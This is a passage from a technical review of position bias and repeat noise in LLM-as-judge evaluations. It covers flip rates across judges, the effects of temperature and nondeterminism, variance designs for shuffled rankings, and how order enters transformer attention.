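| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 4.2% | −0.4 | 2.2% | 2.8% | −0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 5.6% | −1.5 | 8.5% | 7.4% | 1.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 9.5% | 8.6% | 0.9 | 12.1% | 9.8% | 2.3 |
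| GLM-5 | 9.6% | 6.8% | 2.8 | 22.7% | 16.2% | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 7.0% | 4.4 | 10.5% | 6.8% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 13.7% | 11.4% | 2.3 | 19.6% | 13.4% | 6.2 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1% | 11.4% | 6.7 | 15.6% | 12.4% | 3.2 |

The excess is at most 7 points on either benchmark, close to the 1 to 6 points that Lukassen and colleagues found for their 2026 judges. The two studies' results seem to differ mainly because only one study subtracts repeat noise.

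The paper doesn't explain how it combines three runs into a single flip rate. If it compares the majority verdicts in the two orders, chance affects the flip rate less than it affects single runs, so the subtraction removes too much. That might explain why some values are negative. In that case, the true excess would lie between the figures in the table and the raw flip rates.

The correction makes much less difference to some older judges in the study. Qwen 3 8B almost never changed its verdict on a repeated prompt, so excess flips account for at least 18 of its 18.9 points on MT-Bench and 34 of its 36.7 points on JudgeBench. GPT-4o-mini had an excess of at least 8 points on MT-Bench and 26 on JudgeBench.

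### Do more capable judges flip less?

More accurate judges generally flip less often, meaning that swapping the candidates changes fewer of their verdicts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested eight judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges. Four were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four were successive releases of MiniMax M2. The correlation between accuracy and flip rate was −0.957. Qwen3-1.7B chose the better response only 46% of the time and flipped on 32.0% of pairs. The MiniMax models flipped on 11.7% to 14.7%.

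The eight models come from only two families, so they are not independent cases and the exact correlation means little. But the larger study shows the same pattern. Across the 17 judges for which Norman and colleagues report flip rates, the correlation between flip rate and agreement with the reference labels is about −0.89 on JudgeBench and −0.74 on MT-Bench. Among the 2026 judges in the October study, the two with the lowest accuracy also had the most excess flips.

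Part of this relationship is arithmetic. Without ties, a judge that flips on a pair is right in one order and wrong in the other. Its accuracy over both orders is therefore at most

$$1 - \frac{\text{flip rate}}{2}.$$

A judge that flips on 40% of pairs can't be more than 80% accurate, even if all its other verdicts are correct. A low flip rate doesn't show that a judge is accurate, because it can pick the wrong candidate in both orders.

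One exception to the general trend is MiniMax M2.7, which ranked fifth of 21 judges on JudgeBench but had the second-highest flip rate on MT-Bench. Newer releases don't always have lower flip rates either. Of the four MiniMax models compared on LLMBar, the newest, M2.7, had the highest rate, 14.7%.

Yang and colleagues take that 14.7% as evidence that stronger judges are still biased. They didn't repeat the unswapped prompts, so the figure also includes random changes. In tests by Norman and colleagues, M2.7 changed 11% to 12% of its verdicts when given the same prompt again. If it was equally noisy on LLMBar, order accounts for only about 3 of the 14.7 points. Its noise on LLMBar may have been lower, because the two teams used different prompts and slightly different temperatures.

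### A judge that nearly always chose the second slot

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) report the year's most extreme result in *BayesJudge*, a statistical model that combines the verdicts of people and LLM judges. They sampled 1,000 pairs of summaries from SummEval, a collection of summaries generated by 16 systems from 100 news articles. Both summaries in a pair covered the same article. Three judges compared each pair in both orders at temperature 0. The prompt told them to reply with a single letter: A, B, or C for a tie.

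The table shows how many of the 1,000 verdicts changed after the swap, and how:

| Judge | Changed | First slot won twice | Second slot won twice | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

The other changes are those in which the judge chose a winner in one order and a tie in the other.

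BayesJudge summarizes each judge's preference for a slot in one number, $\beta$. Let $\theta$ measure how much better candidate A is than candidate B. The model assumes that

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \begin{cases} 2\theta + 2\beta & \text{if A comes first,} \\ 2\theta - 2\beta & \text{if B comes first.} \end{cases}$$

A positive $\beta$ means the judge favors the first slot, and a negative $\beta$ means it favors the second. With only one order, a large $\theta$ and a large $\beta$ would look the same. With both orders, adding the two equations isolates $\theta$ and subtracting them isolates $\beta$.

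The estimate for Haiku 4.5 is −2.35, which gives odds of $e^{4.7}$, or about 110 to 1, in favor of the second of two equally good summaries. The estimate for GPT-4o-mini is −0.57, which gives odds of about 3 to 1. The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is −0.11, which is compatible with no preference. These estimates come from a model in which a judge's preference for a slot is equally strong on every pair, so the odds are something like averages and may be far off for any particular pair.

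Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the verdict changes when the same prompt is repeated without a swap. This omission hardly matters for Haiku 4.5, because random changes would not favor the second slot by 794 to 1. It could matter for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose changes were fewer and much more evenly divided between the two slots.

### Why do the 2026 results differ?

Repeat noise explains much of the apparent conflict between the results on chatbot answers, as the corrected figures show. It can't explain the result for Haiku 4.5 on summaries. The studies also differ in which judges they use, how close the candidates are, whether they allow ties, and whether the judge explains its verdict.

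#### Different judges

The study by Norman and colleagues includes many judges released between mid-2024 and 2026, several of them small or cheap, while the October study includes none. The two judges with the largest position biases in the Norman study, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are both from April 2025. An average over all 21 judges reflects the models of 2024 and 2025 as much as those of 2026.

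GPT-4o appears in both studies. Its first-slot share differed from one half by about 0.11 in the October study, but by at most 0.045 in the other. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, but the comparison still makes it unlikely that Lukassen and colleagues found so little bias in the new judges because their test was lenient.

#### The closeness of the pairs

A judge flips more often when the candidates are similar. In the test by Feng and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped more than three times as often when one model had written all the answers. Yet it had the smallest position bias of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, so a near-zero bias on that benchmark does not show how often a judge flips on close pairs.

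Shi and colleagues found the same pattern across all their judges, but their method partly creates it. They measure the gap between two models by how far the win rate is from one half, and they count each order-dependent pair as half a win for both sides. If a judge is consistent on 40% of pairs, the win rate can't go above 70%, even if one model wins all of those. A wide gap is therefore possible only when consistency is high. The results from Feng and colleagues and from Peiyi Wang and colleagues don't have this problem, because both teams chose which models to compare before they measured flips.

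The October study includes both easy and close pairs. In one easy pair, the task is to write a brief sentence. The preferred response is such a sentence, and the rejected one is a question about what the task is. Other pairs are much harder to separate, and the researchers note that some rejected responses may be as good as the preferred ones. Nobody has yet published excess flips for the newest judges on a set of only close pairs. For seven corrections of one sentence or several drafts by one model, 6 points could be far too low.

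#### Ties

A tie option can raise or lower the flip rate. It can raise the rate because a change between a win and a tie also counts as a flip. On SummEval, such changes made up 9% of all changes for GPT-4o-mini, 12% for Haiku 4.5 and 25% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It can lower the rate because an undecided judge can declare a tie in both orders, which counts as consistent, whereas a judge that has to choose might pick the same slot twice, which is a flip.

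None of the studies ran the same judge on the same pairs with and without ties, so the net effect of allowing ties is unknown. It is probably too small to explain the largest differences. Even without counting pairs that involved a tie, Haiku 4.5 changed its choice on 795 of the 1,000 pairs of summaries.

#### Explanations

Lukassen and colleagues asked for an explanation before the verdict, while Zhang and colleagues allowed only one letter. A judge may rely more on the slot when it can't reason in writing. Results from the typed decision models, which write no text, offer some support for this. Perplexity Decider and Clef, both built on Qwen3.8-27B, had excess flips of 8 and 14 points, compared with 6 for Qwen itself with an explanation. However, these models also had extra training, and Lukassen and colleagues say their design can't separate the effect of that training from the effect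 of the missing explanation.

Wang, Zhang and Choi, however, found that explanations made severe position bias more common in judges from 2023 and 2024. Explanations may help some judges and harm others, or their effect may have changed as models improved.

#### Claude Haiku 4.5 as a test case

Haiku 4.5 is the best case for testing these explanations because it appears in two of the studies, with very different results. Norman and colleagues found a flip rate of 12.3% on MT-Bench and 16.4% on JudgeBench, and the first slot's share of verdicts on MT-Bench was only 0.041 away from one half. In the other study, which used SummEval, the flip rate was 90.8%, and the first slot won only about a tenth of the verdicts, counting ties as half. Model generation can't explain the gap, since both teams name the same model. Both also ran it at temperature 0 and allowed ties.

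The summaries alone can't be the reason either. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the same 1,000 pairs with the same prompt and changed its verdict after a swap on only 14%. GPT-4o-mini did so on 33%, less than its 38% on JudgeBench. So neither close candidates nor a one-letter reply makes every judge choose by position. If the Haiku 4.5 result is real, something about this prompt or material affects that model in particular.

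Claude 3 Haiku, from the same model family, changed its verdict when the candidates were swapped on 43% of pairs on MT-bench, where it mildly preferred the second slot, and on 77% on DevBench, where it preferred that slot very strongly. This makes a large jump between tasks more believable, though Claude 3 Haiku is a much older model.

Misread replies are another possible explanation. If a judge ignores the instruction and writes a paragraph, a program that searches it for a letter may find the same letter in both orders. A program can also insert a default verdict when it can't read a reply, as Yang and colleagues found in their own experiment on debates between judges, where their program replaced every unreadable first-round verdict with A. Enough replies misread in either way would look the same as a strong preference for one slot. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many replies were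 unreadable, so it would be wise to check the raw replies before treating 794 to 1 as a property of the model.

If the replies show no problems, two more runs would help tell whether the prompt or the material causes the preference for the second slot. The first would give Haiku 4.5 the same summaries with a prompt that asks for an explanation, and the second would give it the MT-Bench pairs with the one-letter prompt. If the preference disappears in the first run and appears in the second, the prompt is responsible. If it persists in the first and is absent from the second, the material is responsible.

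## How much does the result vary when a longer list is reshuffled or the same prompt is repeated?

In the largest published test with five candidates per prompt, two shuffles of the same list gave different winners about 23% of the time. Some of that variation would probably occur even if the same prompt were repeated without reshuffling. The overall ranking of the five systems was very stable, because changes on single questions largely cancel out over thousands of questions.

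### What temperature does

The probabilities of the possible next tokens come from scores $z_i$ that the model computes. The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the probabilities favor the token with the highest score:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The program then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that at temperature 0, the program should always take the most likely token.

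Suppose a judge that answers with one letter gives A a probability of 70% and B 30% at temperature 1. Two runs of the same prompt then disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). At temperature 0.5, A's probability rises to 84% and the disagreement rate falls to 26%. At temperature 0, the judge always picks A, so repeating the prompt can't show that the decision is still as close as before.

Temperature also changes how large an order effect looks. If a candidate has a 55% chance of winning in the first slot and a 45% chance in the second at temperature 1, the verdict changes on 50.5% of swaps and 49.5% of plain repeats, an excess of only 1 percentage point. At temperature 0, the same candidate always wins in the first slot and always loses in the second, so the verdict changes on every swap and on no repeats, an excess of 100 points. Excess flips are therefore hard to compare between studies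 that used different temperatures, especially for close candidates.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

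Thinking Machines Lab considers a common explanation for language models' changing answers mostly wrong. The explanation is that a graphics chip does many calculations in parallel and adds up the results in whatever order they finish. The lab's researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip and got exactly the same result every time.

Their explanation is that servers process several users' requests together in a batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different scores at different times, even though every calculation is repeatable for a given batch.

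These differences are tiny and usually don't affect the answer. But they can change the most likely token when two scores are nearly equal, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), which lists LLM judging among the affected uses. A judge that writes an explanation first is more susceptible than one that answers with a single letter, because one different word early in the explanation can lead to a different argument and verdict.

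In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve judges scored 977 Portuguese school essays from 0 to 1,000, three times each at temperature 0.7. Every prompt contained a single essay, so candidate order played no role. Repeated scores for an essay had a standard deviation of about 43 points.

In a smaller test at temperature 0, the variance between repeats was 38% to 100% lower, depending on the judge, and one judge became fully repeatable. For the mid-priced and expensive judges, the variance fell by 44% to 61%, so the standard deviation fell by only 25% to 38%. Setting the temperature to 0 is worthwhile, but it doesn't replace measuring repeat noise.

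### Fifty trials of the same comparison

Yagubyan repeated each comparison 50 times, far more often than most studies of judges do. The 29 questions covered ten categories, such as writing, coding and ethics. Each had one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o, and the two were close in quality, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judged each pair at temperature 1, with ties allowed, and then ten more times at temperature 0.

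The table shows the share of trials that went against the majority verdict on the same question:

| Measure | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Average, temperature 1 | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median question, temperature 1 | 4% | 6% |
| Least stable question, temperature 1 | 46% | 56% |
| Questions with the same verdict in all 50 trials | 8 of 29 | 10 of 29 |
| Average, temperature 0 | 2.8% | 7.9% |

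Most of the instability came from a minority of questions. The 56% figure is possible only because there were three verdicts, so the most common one can account for less than half the trials.

Yagubyan concludes that about one in seven verdicts would change on a rerun. But the 14% average measures how often single trials differ from the majority verdict, not how often they differ from each other. If a share $m$ of trials goes against the majority and there are no ties, two random trials disagree with probability $2m(1-m)$, which is nearly $2m$ when $m$ is small. The published averages then imply that a rerun would change between 14% and 21% of verdicts.

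These rates also include order effects, because the two answers appeared in random order. This matters most at temperature 0, where the study attributes the remaining changes to the provider's hardware and batching. On one question, GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts split evenly even at temperature 0. A judge that always gave the same verdict on an identical prompt would produce that split if it always chose the answer shown first and each answer came first in five of the ten trials.

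The study also reports that GPT-4o-mini has a position bias, because "A" won the majority on 21 of 29 questions. But A was always GPT-4o-mini's own answer. If the order was random, A appeared in each slot in about half the trials, so its majorities are better evidence of a preference for those answers than for a slot. "A" also can't simply mean "first slot", because then a judge that always preferred the same answer would split its verdicts about evenly between A and B, and the median in the table would be close to 50%, not 4%.

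A single trial matched the majority of all 50 trials 86.6% of the time. A majority vote among three trials matched it about 90% of the time, and a vote among 11 about 95%. Closer decisions need more trials. If a judge picks A in 90% of trials, a vote among three picks A 97% of the time. If it picks A in only 60%, even a vote among 11 picks A 75% of the time.

Yagubyan calls the minority verdicts "incorrect", but the study has no correct answers to compare them with. A vote among many trials finds the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong.

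The judges also scored each answer on its own 50 times. Repeated scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6 on a scale from 1 to 10, while the average gap between the two answers was 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. So if each answer is scored once and they get a 9 and an 8, that is weak evidence that the first is better.

### Lists of three

Shi and colleagues had four of their judges choose the best of three answers to MT-bench questions. Each judge was given every list in three orders, so that each answer appeared once in each position. A judge counted as consistent on a list only if it chose the same answer all three times.

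Consistency was mostly lower than for pairs, but three verdicts also have more chances to disagree than two. Suppose each verdict is an independent draw between two possible winners, and two verdicts disagree with probability $f$. All three then agree with probability $1 - 1.5f$. The table uses this formula to predict the consistency for lists from the result for pairs:

| Judge | Pairs, both orders agree | Prediction for three orders | Lists of three, all orders agree |
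|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76% | 64% | 68% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 73% | 67% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62% | 43% | 55% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70% | 55% | 34% |

Only GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse than predicted, and 12% of its replies to the list prompts were unusable. The prediction is rough, since a list has three possible winners and the lists and pairs contained answers from different models. Still, the lower figures for the other three judges are not good evidence that a third candidate made them more sensitive to order. Shi and colleagues measured how much results varied when the same prompt was repeated only for pairs, so it's unclear how many of the changes on lists were due to chance.

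### Shuffled lists of five

In *RankPrompt*, Hu, Ge and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 rank five of its own answers to each reasoning problem three times, shuffling the answers before each run. They compared a zero-shot prompt, which told GPT-4 to compare the answers step by step, with the RankPrompt prompt, which added a worked example of such a comparison. With the example, the ranking stayed the same in all three runs on 75% to 85% of problems, depending on the task. The zero-shot prompt was less consistent and 1 to 3 percentage points less accurate.

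The 2024 results may not carry over to open-ended writing, because they come from reasoning problems with right answers. The researchers also never ran the same order twice, so part of the zero-shot prompt's lower consistency could be random variation between runs.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) ran a much larger experiment in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. They compared five versions of Llama 3.1 8B, four of them trained on different selections or weightings of human preferences. Each version answered 3,000 questions about principles that a representative group of Americans had chosen for AI systems. GPT-5.2 then ranked the five answers to each question five times at temperature 0, with a new shuffle each time, for a total of 15,000 rankings.

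Without position bias, each slot would contain the winner 20% of the time. The actual shares ranged from 17.9% to 22.4%. With 15,000 rankings, the standard error of each share is about 0.3 percentage points, so the bias is real but small.

Single rankings varied much more than these shares suggest. The average Kendall's tau between two rankings of the same answers was 0.776, so about 1.1 of the ten pairs changed order on average. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two ratings, was 0.71 for the first choice. If chance agreement is 20% to 22%, as the published scores suggest, two rankings put different answers first about 23% of the time.

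Sana and colleagues didn't send any order twice, so we don't know how much of the 23% comes from variation between runs of the same prompt. Temperature 0 reduces that share but doesn't necessarily eliminate it.

Shuffling prevents one system from always having the most favorable position, but each verdict still depends on the order the judge sees. *Searching for Sound-Meaning Collisions* (2026), a study of pun translation, reports that order influenced which candidates its judges selected even after randomization, but it does not quantify the effect.

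### Much longer lists

Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave models lists of 5 to 160 options with exactly one correct answer. The correct answers were spread evenly over the slots, but the models' choices shifted toward the early slots as the lists grew. With 160 options in a medical diagnosis task, Qwen3-30B chose from the first fifth of the list 46% of the time, Phi-4-mini 69% and Llama 3.1 8B 81%. An unbiased model would do so about 20% of the time.

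The models still favored the early slots when the researchers reversed the numbering, giving the first option the highest number. The number labels were therefore not the main cause of this preference.

Accuracy also fell as the number of options grew. In finding a relevant passage, Qwen3-30B dropped from 99.3% with five options to 91.2% with 160, and Phi-4-mini dropped from 88.0% to 28.7%. GPT-5.4 was tested only on the medical test, where its accuracy fell from 98.5% with five options to 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640.

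The exact figures don't transfer to judges, because finding one correct option is a different task from judging which of several acceptable answers is best. They are also weak evidence about lists of seven, since most of the decline came with far longer lists. But a small position bias measured on five candidates is no reason to expect a small one on a hundred.

### Separating order, chance and the choice of questions

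An experiment can measure the sources of variation separately if it shows the judge each list in several orders and sends each order more than once. Suppose there are $N$ questions, $K$ random orders per question and $R$ repeats of each order. The score of one system on question $i$, in order $k$ and repeat $r$, is

$$y_{ikr} = \mu + a_i + b_{ik} + e_{ikr}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the system's average score over all questions of this kind, $a_i$ is the effect of the question, $b_{ik}$ is the effect of the order on that question, and $e_{ikr}$ is repeat noise. The score could be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, or the human rating of the candidate that the judge chose. If the three effects have variances $\sigma_a^2$, $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the variance of the average over the whole test is

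$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_a^2 + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{KR}\right).$$

The formula assumes that the questions are a random sample, that each question gets its own independent shuffles, and that repeats are independent of each other. Repeats may not be independent if the provider returns a stored answer, or if they all run at the same time on the same server.

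When someone reruns the same benchmark, the test questions are fixed, so the first term drops out and only order and repeat noise can change the result. The four shuffled GPT-4 runs on grammatical error correction were reruns of this kind, so their spread combines $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$.

For example, let the standard deviations be 0.4 for questions, 0.2 for order and 0.1 for repeat noise. The table compares four ways of running the test:

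| Design | Calls | Standard deviation of one question's result between runs | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions, one order, sent once | 1,000 | 0.22 | 0.0145 |
| 1,000 questions, one order, sent five times | 5,000 | 0.20 | 0.0142 |
| 1,000 questions, five orders, each sent once | 5,000 | 0.10 | 0.0130 |
| 5,000 questions, one order, sent once | 5,000 | 0.22 | 0.0065 |

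Repeating the same order barely helps here, because it leaves the order effect in place. With a fixed number of calls per question, new orders are always at least as good as repeats for reducing the variance. Repeats serve only to measure how much of the variation is noise. Adding questions, if more are available, is the best way to compare systems on average, but it doesn't help to choose the best answer to one particular question, where extra orders help most.

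The variance among repeats of one order estimates $\sigma_e^2$. The variance among the averages for different orders of one question estimates $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2/R$, where $R$ is the number of repeats per order. Subtracting the estimate of $\sigma_e^2/R$ gives an estimate of $\sigma_b^2$, the variance due to order.

The standard error of the overall average is the standard deviation of the question averages, each taken over all runs of that question, divided by $\sqrt{N}$. It includes all three sources of variation.

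Treating every run as a separate question is a common mistake, because five rankings of the same answers contain much less information than rankings of five different sets of answers. In the experiment with GPT-5.2, the version trained on all preferences with weights for representativeness beat the unweighted version in 52.0% of comparisons. Resampling the 3,000 questions gave a 95% interval of 50.6% to 53.4%. If the 15,000 rankings, five for each question, had been independent, the interval would have been about 51.2% to 52.8%.

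### Why an average can be steady when single choices are not

If reshuffling moves each question's score with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 1,000 independently shuffled questions has a standard deviation of only

$$\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{1000}} \approx 0.006.$$

The overall win rate can also stay stable while the winners on individual questions change. Suppose a judge compares systems A and B on 1,000 questions. It always chooses A on 400 of them and B on 300. On the other 300, the winner depends on the order, and each system is equally likely to win. A wins 550 questions on average, with a standard deviation of about 9, so its win rate is between 53% and 57% in nearly all runs. Yet any two runs have different winners on about 150 questions.

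Someone who only wants to know whether A is better than B can ignore those 150 changes, but they matter to someone who publishes the winning answer to each question, because another shuffle would change 15% of the published answers.

In GPT-5.2's rankings, about 23% of winners changed between shuffles, but the five systems came out in the same overall order in all 1,000 random resamples of those rankings.

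Even when average scores vary little between repeated runs, they may not reliably separate closely ranked models. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, had GPT-4o Mini repeat its evaluation of 200 items per task ten times. The 95% intervals for the average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide, but neighboring models in the ranking typically differed by about as much. *MÖVE* therefore recommends reading the ranking as broad tiers.

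Averaging also fails if all the questions share the same order. If system A is always in the first slot and that slot adds 0.05 to its score, the average is 0.05 too high. This adds a term to the formula that doesn't shrink as the number of questions $N$ grows. Shuffling the order separately for each question turns this constant error into a random one that largely averages out.

### What to report about shuffled runs

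A report that says only "we shuffled the candidates" leaves out most of what readers need to interpret the result. It should state:

- how many questions, orders per question and repeats per order there were, and whether each question had its own shuffle
- the exact version of the judge, the temperature and the dates of the runs
- whether a figure after ± is the standard deviation of single runs, the standard error of their average or a 95% interval, and whether it includes the uncertainty from the choice of questions
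- how often the winner changed between orders, and how often it changed when the prompt was identical
- how often the winner came from each slot
- how many replies were unusable and what happened to them

A prompt repeated at a later date may not use the same version of the judge. Sunkavalli notes that some model names don't refer to a fixed version, so a provider can change the model behind them. Scores can differ between versions. In the essay study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays an average of 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 on a 1,000-point scale.

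An experimenter can measure how often the winner changes using a random sample of questions instead of the whole test. With 200 questions, making two shuffles of each list and sending each one twice takes 800 calls. If the winner changes about 10% of the time, between orders or between repeats, the estimated rate will be accurate to within about 4 percentage points.

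## Why does order affect the verdict, and when does it matter most?

A language model processes the candidates in sequence, so it never treats the first and second identically. The resulting preference for one position usually changes the verdict only when the judge otherwise has little preference between the candidates. Researchers know how order enters the computation, but they can't yet predict which position a given judge will favor.

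### How order enters the computation

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and updates these numbers layer by layer, using information from other tokens. This step is called attention. In simplified form, it gives token $i$ the new value

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}},$$

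where $v_j$ is the information that token $j$ offers and $s_{ij}$ is a score for how relevant it is to token $i$. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, trace position bias to two features of this step. The other parts of a transformer treat a token the same wherever it stands.

In causal attention, the sum stops at $j = i$, so a token can use only itself and the text before it. If answer A comes before answer B, the model can use A when processing B, but not the reverse. Only the text after both answers can draw on both in full. Swapping the answers therefore changes how the model represents each of them, even though their wording stays the same.

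The other is position encoding, which makes the score $s_{ij}$ depend on the distance between the two tokens. The most common method, rotary position embedding, tends to give distant tokens less weight. This should help the last candidate, which is closest to where the judge writes its verdict.

Wang and colleagues suggest that causal attention has the opposite effect, favoring early text. They gave Llama-3-8B a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position in the list. They then repeated the test with attention between documents blocked. Blocking this attention generally made the most difference when the answer was near the beginning.

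### Blocking attention between the candidates

The researchers also blocked this attention in two judges, so that the second answer's tokens could no longer use the first answer. The position encoding stayed as it was. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench:

| Judge | Attention between answers | Better answer first | Better answer second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Normal | 67.5% | 66.3% |
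| Llama-3-8B | Blocked | 56.3% | 65.8% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | Normal | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | Blocked | 61.3% | 52.2% |

Without a slot preference, the two accuracies in a row would be about equal. Blocking attention gave Llama a clear preference for the second slot, as expected if position encoding alone favors nearby text, but it pushed Qwen further toward the first slot. The idea of two opposite pulls therefore fits Llama but not Qwen. Neither model was trained with blocked attention, and the lower accuracy suggests that blocking it disrupts more than the effect of order.

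Wang and colleagues then removed both sources of asymmetry with a method called PINE. It lets the tokens in each answer attend to the other answer, while within an answer, tokens still can't attend to later ones. PINE also replaces the original positions. It processes each answer as if it came last, and for the text after the answers, it treats the answer that receives more attention as closer. It measures that attention without position encoding, so the original order can't influence it.

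They prove that a model without these two asymmetries gives the same output whichever answer comes first, so order can affect the verdict only through those asymmetries. The proof assumes that each answer's text stays the same when it moves. If an answer's label changes from "Assistant A" to "Assistant B", the label can still influence the verdict.

Judges with the same architecture can favor opposite positions. With normal attention, Qwen1.5-4B was right on 30% of RewardBench pairs when the better answer came first and on 77% when it came second. Qwen1.5-110B was right on 87% when the better answer came first and on 76% when it came second. Both models use causal attention and rotary position embedding, so the difference must come from their size or their training.

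Position bias can occur without causal attention. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of reward models, DeBERTa strongly favored the last answer option, while all the other models favored the first over the last. DeBERTa is a transformer in which every token can use every other, so causal attention can't explain its preference.

Attention weights don't reliably indicate which position a model will favor. When Lin and colleagues gave two models 80 passages to choose from, both chose early passages too often, even though Llama 3.1 8B spread its attention fairly evenly and Phi-4-mini gave more to the later passages.

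### A preference for the slot or for the label?

In an ordinary list, "A" labels the first option, so a judge that often answers "A" may favor either the first position or the letter itself. Wang and colleagues cite the 2023 paper *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* for the finding that models answering multiple-choice questions favor certain options, such as "A".

The usual swap test can't separate a preference for a slot from a preference for its letter. In the study by Lukassen and colleagues, for example, the answer in the first slot is always labelled Assistant A, before and after the swap, so a flipped verdict could come from either preference or both.

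Lin and colleagues broke this link by reversing the numbering, and the models still favored early slots in all three tasks: finding a passage, diagnosing patients and classifying scientific papers. The control used open models and lists of up to 160 numbered options, so it is weaker evidence about the letters A and B in a pairwise prompt.

The same control would work for pairs. Half the prompts would label the first answer A and the second B, and the other half would reverse the letters. Suppose the judge picks the first answer 60% of the time with the usual letters and 54% with the reversed ones, which is 10 and 4 points above an even split. Position then accounts for about 7 points of the preference (the average of 10 and 4), and the letter for about 3 (half the difference between them).

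Software can also create an apparent preference for A. In the study by Lukassen and colleagues, three of the typed decision models always returned A when both options had exactly the same probability. One of them, Tev1, tied 414 times in 15,195 requests. The researchers counted these ties as no verdict, because counting them as A would look like a preference for the first slot.

### Why a slot preference reverses only close calls

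The simple model behind BayesJudge shows when a slot preference changes the verdict. Write $d = 2\theta$ for the judge's log-odds for candidate X over candidate Y when neither slot has an advantage, and $b = 2\beta$ for the advantage of the first slot. The log-odds are then $d + b$ if X comes first and $d - b$ if X comes second. The table converts them to probabilities, with $b = 0.5$ for every pair:

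| Probability that X wins without a slot preference | X first | X second | Does the more probable winner change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 38% | Yes |
| 55% | 67% | 43% | Yes |
| 60% | 71% | 48% | Yes |
| 70% | 79% | 59% | No |
| 90% | 94% | 85% | No |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | No |

The same slot preference reverses the first three verdicts but not the others. If a judge always gives its more probable answer, its verdict flips only when $d$ is between $-b$ and $b$. Here, that means neither candidate would have a probability above 62% without the slot preference. A stronger preference widens this range. Claude Haiku 4.5 nearly always chose the second slot when judging news summaries. The estimate for that case corresponds to $b = -4.7$, which is enough to reverse any verdict with a probability below 99%.

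If the judge instead samples its answer from these probabilities, the excess flip rate is 6 percentage points in the first row and less than 1 point in the 90% row.

The model also predicts that only about half of the least certain verdicts will flip. If the judge favors the first slot, a candidate that narrowly wins there may lose after the swap. But a candidate that narrowly wins from the second slot moves into the favored slot, so that verdict can't flip.

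### What happens when the judge is unsure

Typed decision models are useful for testing this because they return a probability with each verdict. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) had Jev compare 1,850 pairs from RewardBench and JudgeBench in both orders. Swapping the answers changed 95 verdicts, or 5%. Only three of those were among the 1,293 verdicts with a probability of 0.9 or more. Lukassen and colleagues, citing the same experiment, report that the swap changed 46% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6, close to the half that the simple model predicts. Random variation probably contributed little, since Jev gave the same answer every time in 96 repeated requests.

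In their own study of eight typed models, Lukassen and colleagues found that irrelevant cues changed 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 and 3% of those with a probability above 0.9. These figures may have limited relevance to order because they pool nine tests, including claimed majorities, notes about an assistant's identity and padded answers. Swapped answers make up only about 4% of the study's prompts. The Jev experiment is better evidence about order alone.

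In the same study, two cues were exceptions to the pattern and changed even confident verdicts: an emotional tone, and an invented citation added to the better answer. Unlike swapping the order of the answers, both cues alter the text of an answer.

When a judge's probabilities are available, a verdict near 50% is a reason to check the other order.

### How the quality gap affects flips

Similar candidates should produce more close calls. Shi and colleagues found more consistent verdicts when the quality gap between two systems was larger, but they measured that gap from the same verdicts, so part of the link results from how they measured it.

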